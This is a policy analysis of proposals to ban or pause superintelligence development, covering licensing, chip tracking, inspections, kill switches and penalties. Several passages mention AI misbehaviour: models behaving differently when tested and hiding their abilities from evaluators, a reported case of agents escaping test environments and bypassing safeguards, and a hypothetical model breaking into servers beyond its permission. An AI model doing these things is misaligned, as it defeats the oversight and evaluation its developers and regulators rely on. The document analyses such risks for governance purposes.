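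Tests alone cannot establish either claim to a high standard. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that serious failures occur in fewer than one task in a million would therefore take about 3 million clean tests, which is practical. But a popular model might handle a billion tasks a day, and at a rate of one in a million it would fail seriously 1,000 times a day. To show that it should expect fewer than one serious failure in ten years, the developer would need about 11 trillion clean tests, as many tasks as the model would perform in 30 years. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, but a model that recognises a test might behave differently.

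The developer would therefore need to understand why the model behaves as it does, and nobody understands this well enough for large general models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reports that AI agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

The company could probably write a shutdown plan good enough for ControlAI's training licence. It could not honestly give the guarantee that Aguirre requires for AGI, and neither could its competitors. ControlAI's requirement of a "robust" safety case is vaguer, so the result would depend on how strict the regulator was. A strict regulator would in effect ban frontier general systems until the science improved, which is close to what the drafters want. If the regulator were lenient, systems whose behaviour nobody can predict would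 get official approval, which might be worse than no licence because customers and courts would take the approval seriously.

### Who would decide

The regulator's independence matters because so much depends on its judgement. ControlAI's US submission would turn the AI Safety Institute, a small testing body in the Commerce Department, into a permanent agency outside the department. Several commissioners with staggered terms would run it, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission. The president would nominate them and choose the chair, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold much more than half the seats. ControlAI would accept placing the agency in another department, such as Energy, but not in Defense or the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would hinder its work. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute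 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it in Commerce, without licensing powers.

A Scientific Advisory Group of leading academics would advise the AI Safety Board that sets the licensing thresholds. ControlAI does not say who would prevail if the board and the commissioners disagreed.

Fees from the companies could fund the agency. ControlAI cites the Food and Drug Administration, which charges drug companies for reviewing their products, and argues that fees would encourage prompt decisions. But an agency paid to decide promptly may decide less carefully. The FDA also collects from hundreds of firms, while perhaps a dozen companies would apply for training licences. An agency that relied heavily on their fees would lose income whenever one of them gave up on a large model. Charging for compute and application licences as well would spread the fees more widely, and a fixed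 annual levy would make the agency's income depend less on approvals.

The Sanders–Casar bill would put a cabinet secretary in charge. A board of AI experts would give independent scientific and technical advice, but the published descriptions do not mention any power to block an approval. A cabinet department has more weight in government than a commission and could work directly with the State Department on a treaty, but it is much less independent because the president can dismiss the secretary at any time.

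Under ControlAI's British draft, the Home Secretary would have the main powers and could designate a public authority to carry out inspections and other enforcement. The government's AI Security Institute, which already tests frontier models, would be an obvious candidate. The Home Secretary would remain responsible for the authority's work and could still use the same powers directly. The delegation clause covers only enforcement, so the Home Secretary would still write the precautions. These would be set in regulations that take effect unless either House of Parliament objects. The Commons last rejected regulations of this kind in 1979.

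### Whether regulators would stay independent

*A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators that are adequately independent of political decision-making. One critic, who looked for weaknesses in the plan from the standpoint of Chinese politics, considers this unrealistic because regulators in China face pressure from the central government, local officials and favoured companies. The critic expects a regulator there to fail gradually. It would overlook an underreported training run, then accept a test in which a model had hidden its abilities, and eventually a leading laboratory would be close to superintelligence with the regulator either unaware or complicit.

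The critic's examples of regulators with weak independence include those for electricity and finance. China created a separate electricity regulator in the early 2000s, but the state planning agency kept control of prices, and in 2013 the government merged the regulator into its energy administration. In November 2020 the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin and soon after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised regulators. The Ant case shows political control, but the politicians wanted stricter treatment of a powerful company. If China's leaders supported a halt, their control might make enforcement faster, but the halt would be at risk if they changed their minds.

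Local officials might protect a laboratory that brings their region growth and prestige. During the 2013–2017 national campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their factories, until the central government sent its own inspectors. A regulator may also be unable to rely on companies' internal controls. The critic points to Pinduoduo, an online retailer whose internal oversight was too weak to stop its app from exploiting flaws in the Android operating system to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps. A licensing system that depends on developers' own risk plans would have the same weakness.

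The critic recommends aiming for competence, openness and outside verification instead of independence. China's civil nuclear regulators work within ministries that the Communist Party leads, yet international inspectors visit the country's facilities and the sector has a good reputation.

The critic contrasts China with democracies where the separation of powers lets regulators enforce rules against the government's wishes. Recent events in the United States make the contrast look less sharp. Four days after ControlAI submitted its proposal for a bipartisan commission, President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which has a similar structure. A month earlier, an executive order had required independent agencies to send important regulations to the White House for review. ControlAI's proposed commission would be only as independent as the courts allowed,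 and an AI secretary under the Sanders–Casar bill would have even less protection. A president determined to win a race to superintelligence could appoint a secretary who granted charters freely.

The British draft gives the powers to the Home Secretary, a politician, rather than to an independent regulator. A Home Secretary who wanted to attract AI companies could write weak precautions and send few inspectors, but the ban would remain in the statute. Because the draft does not require official consent for a prosecution, a campaign group in England and Wales could begin a private one, although the Director of Public Prosecutions could take over the case and stop it.

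In both countries, reliance on the industry's expertise may be a greater danger than political pressure. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would depend on the industry even more, since most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. ControlAI wants its American agency to develop its own expertise. Britain already has some in the AI Security Institute, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still counts independent verification of companies' safety claims and evidence of safety before release among ten gaps in the country's approach. Outside experts who can check the evidence for themselves, which the critic proposed for China, would also be useful in Britain and the United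 States.

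## Tracking and restricting chips and data centres

Regulators cannot license training runs they do not know about, or enforce a limit on training compute without knowing who has enough chips to exceed it. Most of the plans therefore add rules for hardware, which is the easiest training input to observe.

The main reason to track and restrict AI chips, as Aguirre explains in Keep the Future Human, is that they can't be cheaply copied, easily altered or sent across a border the way software can. They also come from only a few suppliers, which are easy to watch. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors inside them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make those processors. China is developing its own suppliers, so this bottleneck may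 not last.

Large groups of chips are also hard to hide. One H100 draws 700 watts, and a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. Such a data centre needs heavy transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find any site with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

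### Registers and site licences

Section 12 of ControlAI's British draft contains the lightest measure, record-keeping. The Home Secretary could designate companies that produce, supply or control AI computing in the United Kingdom, giving priority to those with a significant national share, and would publish the list. Designated companies would keep records of their customers and regularly report to the government their total capacity, each large customer's share of it, and any material change since the last report.

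The draft defines a large customer by its share of the supplier's capacity, so a big supplier could leave very large customers out of its return. If the regulations set the share at 5%, a cloud company with 200,000 H100s would not have to name a customer renting 9,900 of them, although that customer could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about a month. The Home Secretary could still ask for the full customer register, but would need a reason to look. A fixed number of chips would be a better test. The draft also has a gap for developers that use their own chips, because they would report their total capacity but have no customers to record.

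Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report if it knew or suspected that someone was using its chips to commit an offence under the Act. British banks have a similar duty for money laundering, and the authorities receive more than 800,000 such reports a year from banks and other firms. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer rents and how heavily they are used, but usually not the customer's code. It could therefore recognise a large training run much more easily than it could tell whether the run was illegal. The government would publish guidance on what should make a supplier suspicious. A supplier that ignored its duties without a reasonable excuse would face a civil penalty.

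ControlAI's American submission goes further, proposing a compute licence for sites above 10^17 FLOP/s. Even at full speed, a site at that threshold would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, for a 10^25 FLOP training run. Finishing in three months would take about 3,200 H100s at 40% utilisation. The smallest licensed sites, with about 100 H100s, therefore have only about a thirtieth of the capacity that would worry ControlAI most.

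Even so, covering small sites has some value. A developer could rent 1,000 chips from each of four cloud companies through four subsidiaries, and each company would see only a medium-sized customer. A regulator that collected records from all four might notice the connection. This is the main advantage of licensing over checks that each company carries out itself.

### Controls built into the chips

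Because records are only as reliable as the people who keep them, Aguirre would build some of the rules into the chips, using security features like those that make a stolen phone unusable. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key and accept only software and instructions with a valid signature.

One such feature is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer.

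Each chip could also have a list of the other chips it may connect to. A list of 15 would limit clusters to 16 chips without anyone having to move the chips. Aguirre's licensing scheme would meter each chip's computing, and a chip would stop once it had used the amount that the remote "governor" had authorised. If the governor released 10^23 operations at a time, a cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% would need new permission about every seven hours. Finally, chips could produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute that went into a model. A developer could then show that it had respected a cap without giving the regulator the model.

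The drafters disagree about how soon this could work. Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues argue that current chips probably have security flaws that their owners could exploit, and that owners could refuse a firmware update that added tracking. They rely on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could withstand a capable state that feared getting caught. Scher and colleagues had seen little progress by late 2025, so they counted the two to five years from then. Manufacturers would then need more time to produce the new chips, although engineers might be able to retrofit old ones within one or two years if governments already knew where those chips were.

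Both claims could be right, because they concern different opponents. A large American cloud company would probably not attack the firmware of its own chips, because it has a lot to lose, but a foreign military laboratory might. Weaker controls, which Aarne and colleagues thought possible within months, could be good enough for a domestic law but far too weak for a treaty between rivals.

Location checks are the closest to being used. Engineers have demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia H100s, according to Dorsey's Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). In Congress, the proposed Chip Security Act would require location verification for advanced AI chips. Chipmakers would also have to report possible diversion to restricted buyers, and the Commerce Department would study further methods, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner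 opinion article supporting the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the proposal was due to go into the Senate's annual defence bill.

The act is meant to stop chip smuggling to China, and it would do little to limit training by American companies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, says the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A later law could still require one. But even supporters of chip tracking promise not to build an off switch, which shows how unpopular stronger controls are. Aguirre's metering therefore faces large political obstacles as well as technical ones.

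### Gathering chips into monitored sites

Scher and colleagues believe that, until chips have secure built-in controls, the only feasible alternative to destroying them all is to monitor them by knowing where they are and having access to them. Under MIRI's agreement, any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. A small firm could keep two servers with eight H100s each in its office, but adding a third would break the rule.

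The limit also applies to memory, at 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so an owner could keep only nine. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if very fast links connect them or if they work on the same job.

Sixteen H100s have a combined speed of about 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed they would reach 10^24 FLOP, the agreement's cap on training, in two years. Scher and colleagues also get two years, by assuming that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles their theoretical speed, but run at half that higher speed. At 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, the chips would take five years.

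The two limits support each other. The cluster limit stops people from using unmonitored hardware to exceed the training cap, while the cap restricts what declared data centres can train. With both in place, a developer who stayed within the cluster limit would have to run the chips in secret for years to complete a forbidden training run. Finishing sooner would require more chips, which would be easier to find.

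The combination works less well for models that already exist. The agreement limits their further training to 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in 73 days at full speed, or in about six months at 40% of full speed. Someone could download a strong open model and train it beyond the legal limit on chips that nobody had to declare. Ten small clusters working together over the internet could also reach the main cap of 10^24 FLOP in 73 days, if slow connections didn't reduce their speed. Legally they would be one large cluster, but inspectors would have to notice that they were connected.

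One online critic considered the cluster limit too low, because 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to match the largest known training runs. That estimate is correct for present methods, but the low limit is better understood as a margin of safety. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, giving the same protection would require a limit of about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years. Scher and colleagues accept that officials might need to lower the limit to eight.

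Governments would have 120 days to find every covered cluster and bring it into a declared facility. They would then update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, since somebody might repair them.

Owners would keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they are. Most clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s would have to move to shared sites, where their owners could use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. Governments could encourage the move with cheap electricity, or buy the chips. In the United States, the government can also take private property for public use if it compensates the owner.

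Officials would begin with the largest sites, as the table shows. The times assume full speed.

| Cluster (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The target date for all but the largest clusters is about when a secret training run could first exceed the cap, so officials could leave the smallest clusters until last. However, the schedule conflicts with the agreement's own deadline of 120 days for every covered cluster. Scher and colleagues expect the search for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s to take up to two years, so even an honest government would probably miss the deadline.

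One fairly simple way for inspectors to restrict chips in a declared facility is to replace the fast cables between them with slow ones. Training on many chips requires much faster connections than running a finished model does, so the owner could keep serving customers but could not easily train anything large. This works with today's chips, though somebody would have to make sure the slow cables stayed in place.

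### A moratorium on new data centres

In March, six months before the superintelligence bill, Sanders introduced the blunter *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States, including work already under way. It would cover any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define, and any site above 20 megawatts that has either liquid cooling or racks that can draw at least 20 kilowatts, whether or not anyone uses it for AI.

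If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 20 megawatts can power about 14,000 of them. A site that size could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about three weeks. The moratorium's power threshold is therefore about 140 times higher than the threshold for ControlAI's compute licence, although officials could use the vaguer test to cover smaller sites.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, preventing job losses from AI and sharing the industry's wealth with the public. One of those laws would have to end the moratorium explicitly. New data centres would also have to avoid raising electricity bills or harming the environment, do without subsidies, provide union jobs and win the consent of the communities affected. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of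 these conditions, so they serve as a list of what its supporters want in return for ending it.

The bill would require the Energy Secretary to publish quarterly reports on each data centre's water use, noise, emissions and wages, among other things, but the reports would not have to include the number of chips or the size of any training run. Officials could use subpoenas and inspections to verify the reports. They would learn a site's electricity use and could estimate its number of chips from that, but they would not learn whether the site was training a frontier model or answering customers' questions.

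ControlAI opposes this kind of moratorium even though it wants to stop superintelligence. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that companies would keep using their existing data centres and spend the money they saved on better algorithms. They cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that may have cost $43,000 to train in 2019, whereas an equivalent now costs about $73. Companies could also build in other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates. The United States would have given up economic and military strength in the hope that China would follow.

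They do not object to one country banning superintelligence on its own, because they think an uncontrollable system threatens whoever builds it. But they would restrict compute through agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, because armies, scientists and ordinary businesses all use it. ControlAI's British draft is consistent with this on chips, since it only requires records. The draft's immediate ban on automated AI research is harder to reconcile with their position, because such research, like compute, is a precursor with many legitimate uses.

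The point about existing data centres is strong, because the moratorium would not prevent any training runs on chips already installed. The GPT-2 example is weaker than it looks, because some of the saving comes from newer chips that do more computing for the same money, and a ban on upgrades would keep those chips out of American data centres.

The U.S. Senate bill would also prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. The objection about companies moving abroad overlooks this, perhaps because Leahy and Alfour were writing about data-centre bans in general. Probably no country has comparable laws today, so an American company that moved to the Gulf could not take new American chips with it. The rule would also cut off sales to China, which weakens the charge of unilateral disarmament. But it would not affect chips already abroad or those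 that Chinese companies make, and it would restrict allies as much as rivals.

The best argument for a moratorium is that it would slow AI and be very easy to check. Checking whether a data centre is being built doesn't require defining superintelligence or reading a developer's code. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, which is possible only because companies keep adding chips. Algorithms also improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold annually. If the supply of chips stopped growing, that rate would eventually fall towards the threefold gain from algorithms alone.

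A moratorium would take time to slow AI development, because companies could first move chips from serving customers to training. It also would not ensure that development stopped before becoming dangerous, since algorithms would continue to improve. It would be more useful alongside a training cap than in place of one, because inspectors would have fewer new chips to track.

### What one country can do now

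The measures differ in what they demand of the chips and in who has the power to impose them.

| Measure | Possible with today's chips? | Who could require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier register and returns | Yes | Any country |
| Site licence and customer checks | Yes | Any country |
| Moratorium on new sites | Yes | Any country |
| Moving chips to declared sites | Yes, with inspectors | Any country, on its own territory |
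| Location checks | Demonstrated | Mainly the United States |
| Metering, connection limits and proof of training | Not securely | Mainly the United States |

The United States can more easily require controls built into chips because most of the leading chip designers are American. Britain could require them for chips sold there, but a designer might give up some British sales rather than change its products for everyone.

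Some useful steps require no new technology. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start tracking chips and mapping smuggling routes now, before any agreement exists. In May 2026, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) announced that the Senate had passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports. The bill still needed House approval.

A law that applied only to new chips would miss the many already sold. The think tank CNAS estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia had sold two million H200s. Scher and colleagues say that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. Some researchers expect these older chips to matter less as newer ones outnumber them, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share of the total. Ten thousand H100s could exceed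 MIRI's training cap in little more than a day. The problem would be worst in the first phase and should shrink over a long halt, because AI chips typically last only a few years.

Chips abroad are harder for a single country to track and restrict. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calculated that a deal under discussion in May 2025 with G42, an Emirati company, could supply more than a million H100-equivalents by 2027, enough for the world's largest training cluster. CNAS estimated that new American export rules could let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. None of these chips would appear in an American register of domestic sites, and a developer in London or San Francisco could rent some of them over the internet.

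The British draft covers suppliers that make compute available "in the United Kingdom". It is unclear whether that includes a data centre in Abu Dhabi with customers in London, and the Home Secretary would struggle to collect records from one that refused. The United States has more influence because foreign buyers need its permission to import the best chips. It could make customer records and location checks a condition of each export licence, and block further sales to any buyer that stopped complying.

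## Inspection, shutdown powers and penalties

A company that breaks a ban will try to keep the work out of its records, so a government also needs ways to find the breach, stop it and punish the people responsible. ControlAI's British draft has the most detailed powers of this kind. Suppose an engineer at a London laboratory tells the Home Office that AI agents there have spent six weeks designing and testing new training methods without anyone's approval, and that the resulting model keeps breaking into servers it was not meant to use. If this is true, the laboratory has very probably committed the draft's offence of automated AI research and may also be guilty of developing ASI recklessly.

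### Inspecting the laboratory

Section 25 lets the Home Secretary order a "challenge inspection" on reasonable suspicion that someone has developed ASI or done automated AI research, or is about to. The term comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which one government can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country. No government used that right in the convention's first 25 years, probably because doing so would publicly accuse another state. A Home Secretary would find it much easier to order an inspection within the UK, which involves no such accusation.

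The inspector must come at a reasonable time, show evidence of authority and stay out of private homes. The draft does not require a warrant, but it gives no power to force a locked door, so the inspector might need the police to get a warrant in that case. The inspector can examine equipment, copy records and demand explanations. For automated research, the laboratory's logs would be the best evidence, since they should show which experiments the agents chose and whether anyone approved them beforehand.

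Inspectors can also test the model, or bring in outside experts to do it, and order the staff not to watch, record or keep the results, because a developer who knew the questions could train the next model to pass. The model runs on the laboratory's own servers, which normally log every request, so inspectors would have to make sure the logging was off or move the model elsewhere. Their power to copy data arguably covers the weights, though a second copy would give thieves another target.

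This secrecy could cause trouble at trial. The Home Secretary may disclose only high-level conclusions from the tests, but English prosecutors must normally give the defence any material that might undermine their case. Defence experts would ask for the questions and the full results. A judge can let prosecutors withhold sensitive material, but not if that would make the trial unfair, so prosecutors might have to reveal the tests or do without them. The logs could be enough to prove automated research, but a charge of operating ASI would be much harder to prove without the tests, because the prosecution must show what the model can do.

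### Stopping the work before a trial

The Home Secretary could give the laboratory three kinds of order while the investigation continued.

| Order | Grounds | What it can require | Longest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation notice | Material may be relevant to an investigation | Keep data and equipment unaltered | No limit |
| Suspension notice | Likely or actual breach, and a material risk of contributing to ASI | Stop an activity or stop using equipment | No limit |
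| Emergency direction | A precursor skill is near a level that threatens national security | Any necessary and proportionate step | Six months, renewable |

The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction even if a laboratory had broken no rules. If the London model were good enough at hacking to endanger national security, for example, the Home Secretary could order the laboratory to disconnect it. The Home Secretary would have to set out the evidence, consider milder measures, and give Parliament reasons for each renewal. An emergency direction must concern one of the dangerous skills, so automated research alone would not justify one.

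Suspension notices have fewer safeguards. If there was reason to suspect a breach, the Home Secretary could issue a five-year suspension notice instead of going back to Parliament every six months. The draft provides no right of appeal against any of these orders. The company could ask the High Court for judicial review, but judges would mostly examine whether the minister had acted lawfully and reasonably, and would be reluctant to second-guess a judgement about national security.

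Anyone who ignores an order without a reasonable excuse faces up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. The draft sets no maximum for this fine, so under English law it is unlimited. The draft does set a maximum fine for developing superintelligence, so a company could in principle pay more for obstructing an inspector than for developing superintelligence.

### Conviction and destruction

The maximum fine for a company is £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, the same formula as in the Online Safety Act 2023. A company with £36.5 billion of turnover could pay £3.65 billion, plus up to £5 million for each day the offence continued. Individuals face up to life imprisonment, as they do under Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996. The judge must consider how much control the offender had, whether they were a director or senior manager, what precautions they took and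 whether they cooperated. Automated AI research carries the same penalties.

Turnover is a poor measure of an AI company's size. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up that aims to build safe superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A British company in that position would face a maximum fine of £18 million. The draft also does not specify whether a subsidiary's turnover includes its parent's. If only the subsidiary's own turnover counts, a large American company could limit its potential fine by running its London research through a subsidiary with little revenue, unless prosecutors could also convict the parent.

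After a conviction for developing, deploying or operating ASI, the court must order the forfeiture of everything relevant that went into the system or came out of the work, including weights, training data, code, research records, hardware and all copies. It must then order their destruction unless investigators need them. There is no exception for a cloud company that rented out its chips in good faith. Read literally, the section could require a court to destroy 20,000 H100s worth about $600 million, even if another customer could use them lawfully. Judges would probably look for a narrower reading, because human rights law protects property. Copies abroad are a more serious problem, because a British court could order the company to delete a backup in Oregon but would struggle to check that it had.

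It is less clear that a conviction for automated research would lead to destruction. The draft imposes the same "penalties", but that term may not include forfeiture, and the items must come from the development of an ASI system. The London laboratory could argue that its agents never came close to producing one, and ask to keep the weights.

### Drafting faults

Several references in the May 2026 version of the draft point to the wrong place:

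- Section 20 sets the fine for ignoring the prescribed precautions but cites section 13(7), which tells the Home Secretary to review an assessment. The offence is in section 13(9).
- Section 18 sets the penalties for automated AI research by citing section 14(1), but section 14 has no subsections. The inspection power in section 25 makes the same mistake.

In 2000 the House of Lords held that a court can correct an obvious drafting error if it is sure what Parliament meant, but warned that criminal law may call for a stricter reading. The error in section 18 should be easy to correct because section 14 creates only one offence. The error in section 20 is probably easy to correct too, though a defence lawyer would certainly argue that Parliament had created an offence without a penalty. Correcting it would not be enough, because section 20 also leaves the size of the fine to regulations that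 the Home Secretary might not have made.

A professional drafter could fix the references in an afternoon, and ControlAI may already have done so in the text it published in September.

### Shutting down a data centre

An emergency direction goes to whoever developed or operates the dangerous model. That works if they cooperate and still control it. Otherwise the Home Secretary would need the data centre's owner, who may have broken no law and may run only other people's software, to turn off the machines.

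ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, written with Alex Sobel for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, addresses this gap. It would let a minister direct UK data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it. The amendment defines superintelligence as AI that can autonomously "compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system apparently must be able to do all three, so this definition is narrower than the draft bill's. If Parliament passed both, Britain would have two legal definitions of superintelligence.

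Legal authority to shut down a data centre is of little use if nobody has prepared for it. In written evidence on the same cyber bill, PauseAI UK (2026) pointed out that it did not require anyone to have the technical means to disable an AI system, or a fallback, ready before a crisis. If a hospital or power network cannot run without a compromised AI system, its managers have a strong reason to leave the system on. A minister deciding whether to shut down a big data centre would face the same problem on a larger scale, because it serves thousands of customers unconnected to the emergency.

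The draft bill would require the Home Secretary, within six months of Royal Assent, to prepare plans for a dangerous AI system, including how to keep government and essential services running. The Home Secretary would then have to test the plans in an exercise every six months. The plans would also cover systems developed abroad, where the minister could not order a shutdown.

ControlAI's American version of *A Narrow Path* gives developers more of the responsibility by requiring a company to submit shutdown procedures before it can get a training licence. The advantage is that somebody works out how to stop the system before training it. Aguirre's metered chips would go further and stop unless they kept receiving permission, so officials would not have to notice an emergency and reach the right data centre in time. But the chips would also stop if the authorising server failed, and the secure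 version does not exist yet.

### Penalties in the other plans

| Plan | Individuals | Companies | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK draft bill | Up to life in prison | £18 million or 10% of turnover | Prosecutors |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Up to 20 years in prison | Dissolution | Federal government |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Liability for serious misconduct | Strict liability for harm | Mainly people harmed |
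| MIRI agreement | National law | National law | Each government |

According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the American penalties apply to anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent either the pause or the ban. Cappelletti reports that the 20-year maximum applies only in some cases, so lesser violations may carry shorter sentences. The summary compares the maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, though federal law is stricter there, with a minimum of 25 years for making an atomic weapon without authority.

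For companies, the summary prescribes the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company. This would deter a rich company more than a fine it could pay from a year's profits. It is also hard to reverse. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a federal conviction in 2002 and had almost no staff left when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Prosecutors have since often preferred settlements with large companies, and they might hesitate to dissolve an AI developer whose models run in hospitals and banks. Dissolution also leaves open who gets the weights. The new federal agency would supervise the destruction of ASI, but a model that was only too advanced for the pause might be the company's most valuable asset, and the company's creditors would want to sell it.

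Aguirre would rely more on the civil courts. Developers of the most dangerous systems would face strict liability, and a claimant could recover the full loss from any one of the companies responsible. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. People harmed could sue without waiting for a regulator, and insurers would have reason to examine a developer's precautions before offering cover. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so a $10 trillion loss would cost its shareholders no more than one that just bankrupted it. Lawsuits would also be impossible after the catastrophe that most worries the drafters.

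MIRI's agreement leaves search warrants, rules of evidence, fines and prison terms to each country. This spares governments the years it would take to agree on a common criminal law, but one country could punish an illegal training run with life imprisonment and another with a small fine. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same weakness, although it requires its members to make violations a crime.

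### Deterrence and disclosure

Criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. A rough measure of how strongly a fine deters a company is the fine multiplied by the probability of a conviction. If the maximum fine is £2 billion and the chance of a conviction is one in four, the expected cost is £500 million, which a leading AI company might willingly pay to be first to superintelligence. Prison deters directors better than a company fine does, because they cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders.

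Severe sentences also give people a reason to hide mistakes. Suppose a manager at the London laboratory discovers on a Monday that the agents have worked all weekend without approval, and lets them finish. The manager could face life imprisonment. Destroying records required under the monitoring rules or the precautions, or defying a preservation notice, carries only two years. A judge would count the cover-up against the manager if it were discovered, but hiding the evidence might prevent the more serious charge from reaching court.

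ControlAI proposes a self-reporting scheme, under which the Home Secretary would have to make regulations so that fear of prosecution did not deter people from reporting accidents. The scheme would also reduce the liability of anyone who gave useful information about another person's offence before coming under investigation. It would protect only those who could show that they had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence. Careful laboratories would probably report their accidents, but a laboratory that had skipped a precaution would have the most to hide and no promise of protection.

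American experience with price-fixing cartels suggests that a promise of leniency has to be firm. Until 1993, the Justice Department received about one confession a year under its leniency policy. It then guaranteed immunity to the first company that confessed before an investigation began, and applications rose to more than one a month. The British draft promises only reduced liability and leaves the size of the reduction to regulations. Another model is the American aviation scheme, under which pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. That scheme excludes crimes, however, and under the British draft most serious mistakes in AI development could be crimes.

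Whistle-blowers would get anonymous channels to law enforcement, protection at work and immunity from prosecution if they acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Employers who retaliated could go to prison. But the immunity covers offences "under this Part", meaning Part 4 of the draft, on enforcement. Taken literally, this wording would give the engineer who reported the London laboratory immunity for obstructing an inspector but not for six weeks of helping with automated research, which is an offence under Part 3. This is the most damaging drafting fault, because the people who know most about an illegal project have usually worked on it, and under the draft participants are themselves guilty of the offence.

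The criminal offences would take effect three months after Royal Assent, but the Home Secretary would have six months to create both reporting schemes. For up to three months, staff could face life imprisonment without knowing what protection they would get for coming forward.

Sanders and Casar's summary does not mention whistle-blowers. Since January 2026, California has protected employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. That would help because many of these employees work in the state, but a state law cannot give immunity from federal prosecution.

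### Catching a breach in time

If a supplier's report took two weeks to reach an investigator and the inspection took another three, a month-long training run would be over before anyone could suspend it. Plans that make developers apply or report before training give officials more time. Under the British draft, the Home Office would have to learn of a project some other way while it was still in preparation. That is possible for a very large project, because the company must secure chips, electricity and staff months ahead, and hundreds of people may know about it.

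Automated research is much harder to detect from outside. A few hundred agents running small experiments look like any other heavy use of a data centre, and nobody at the supplier can see whether a person approved each stage. The government would rely almost entirely on insiders, who may not know whether the agents have exceeded their instructions.

Reports of AI failures might reveal some dangerous systems after their release. PauseAI UK objects that the cyber bill would judge an incident by measures such as its duration and the number of people affected, which could miss an AI that failed in an entirely new way but did little damage. The group wants new kinds of failure to count as significant, and wants the AI Security Institute to receive technical details of AI incidents within 72 hours.

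Once training ends, an investigator has even less time. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can send abroad in about 13 minutes. A preservation notice would not prevent this, because it forbids deleting or altering data but not copying it. The inspectors at the London laboratory should therefore arrive with a suspension notice that forbids any transfer of the weights, and serve it before they ask to see the model.

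## The order of steps before and after a treaty

Inspectors can stop a training run only if the law authorizing them is in force, and the plans differ by years on when that law would take effect. Some restrictions would apply from the first day, while others would apply only after officials write regulations or foreign governments sign an agreement.

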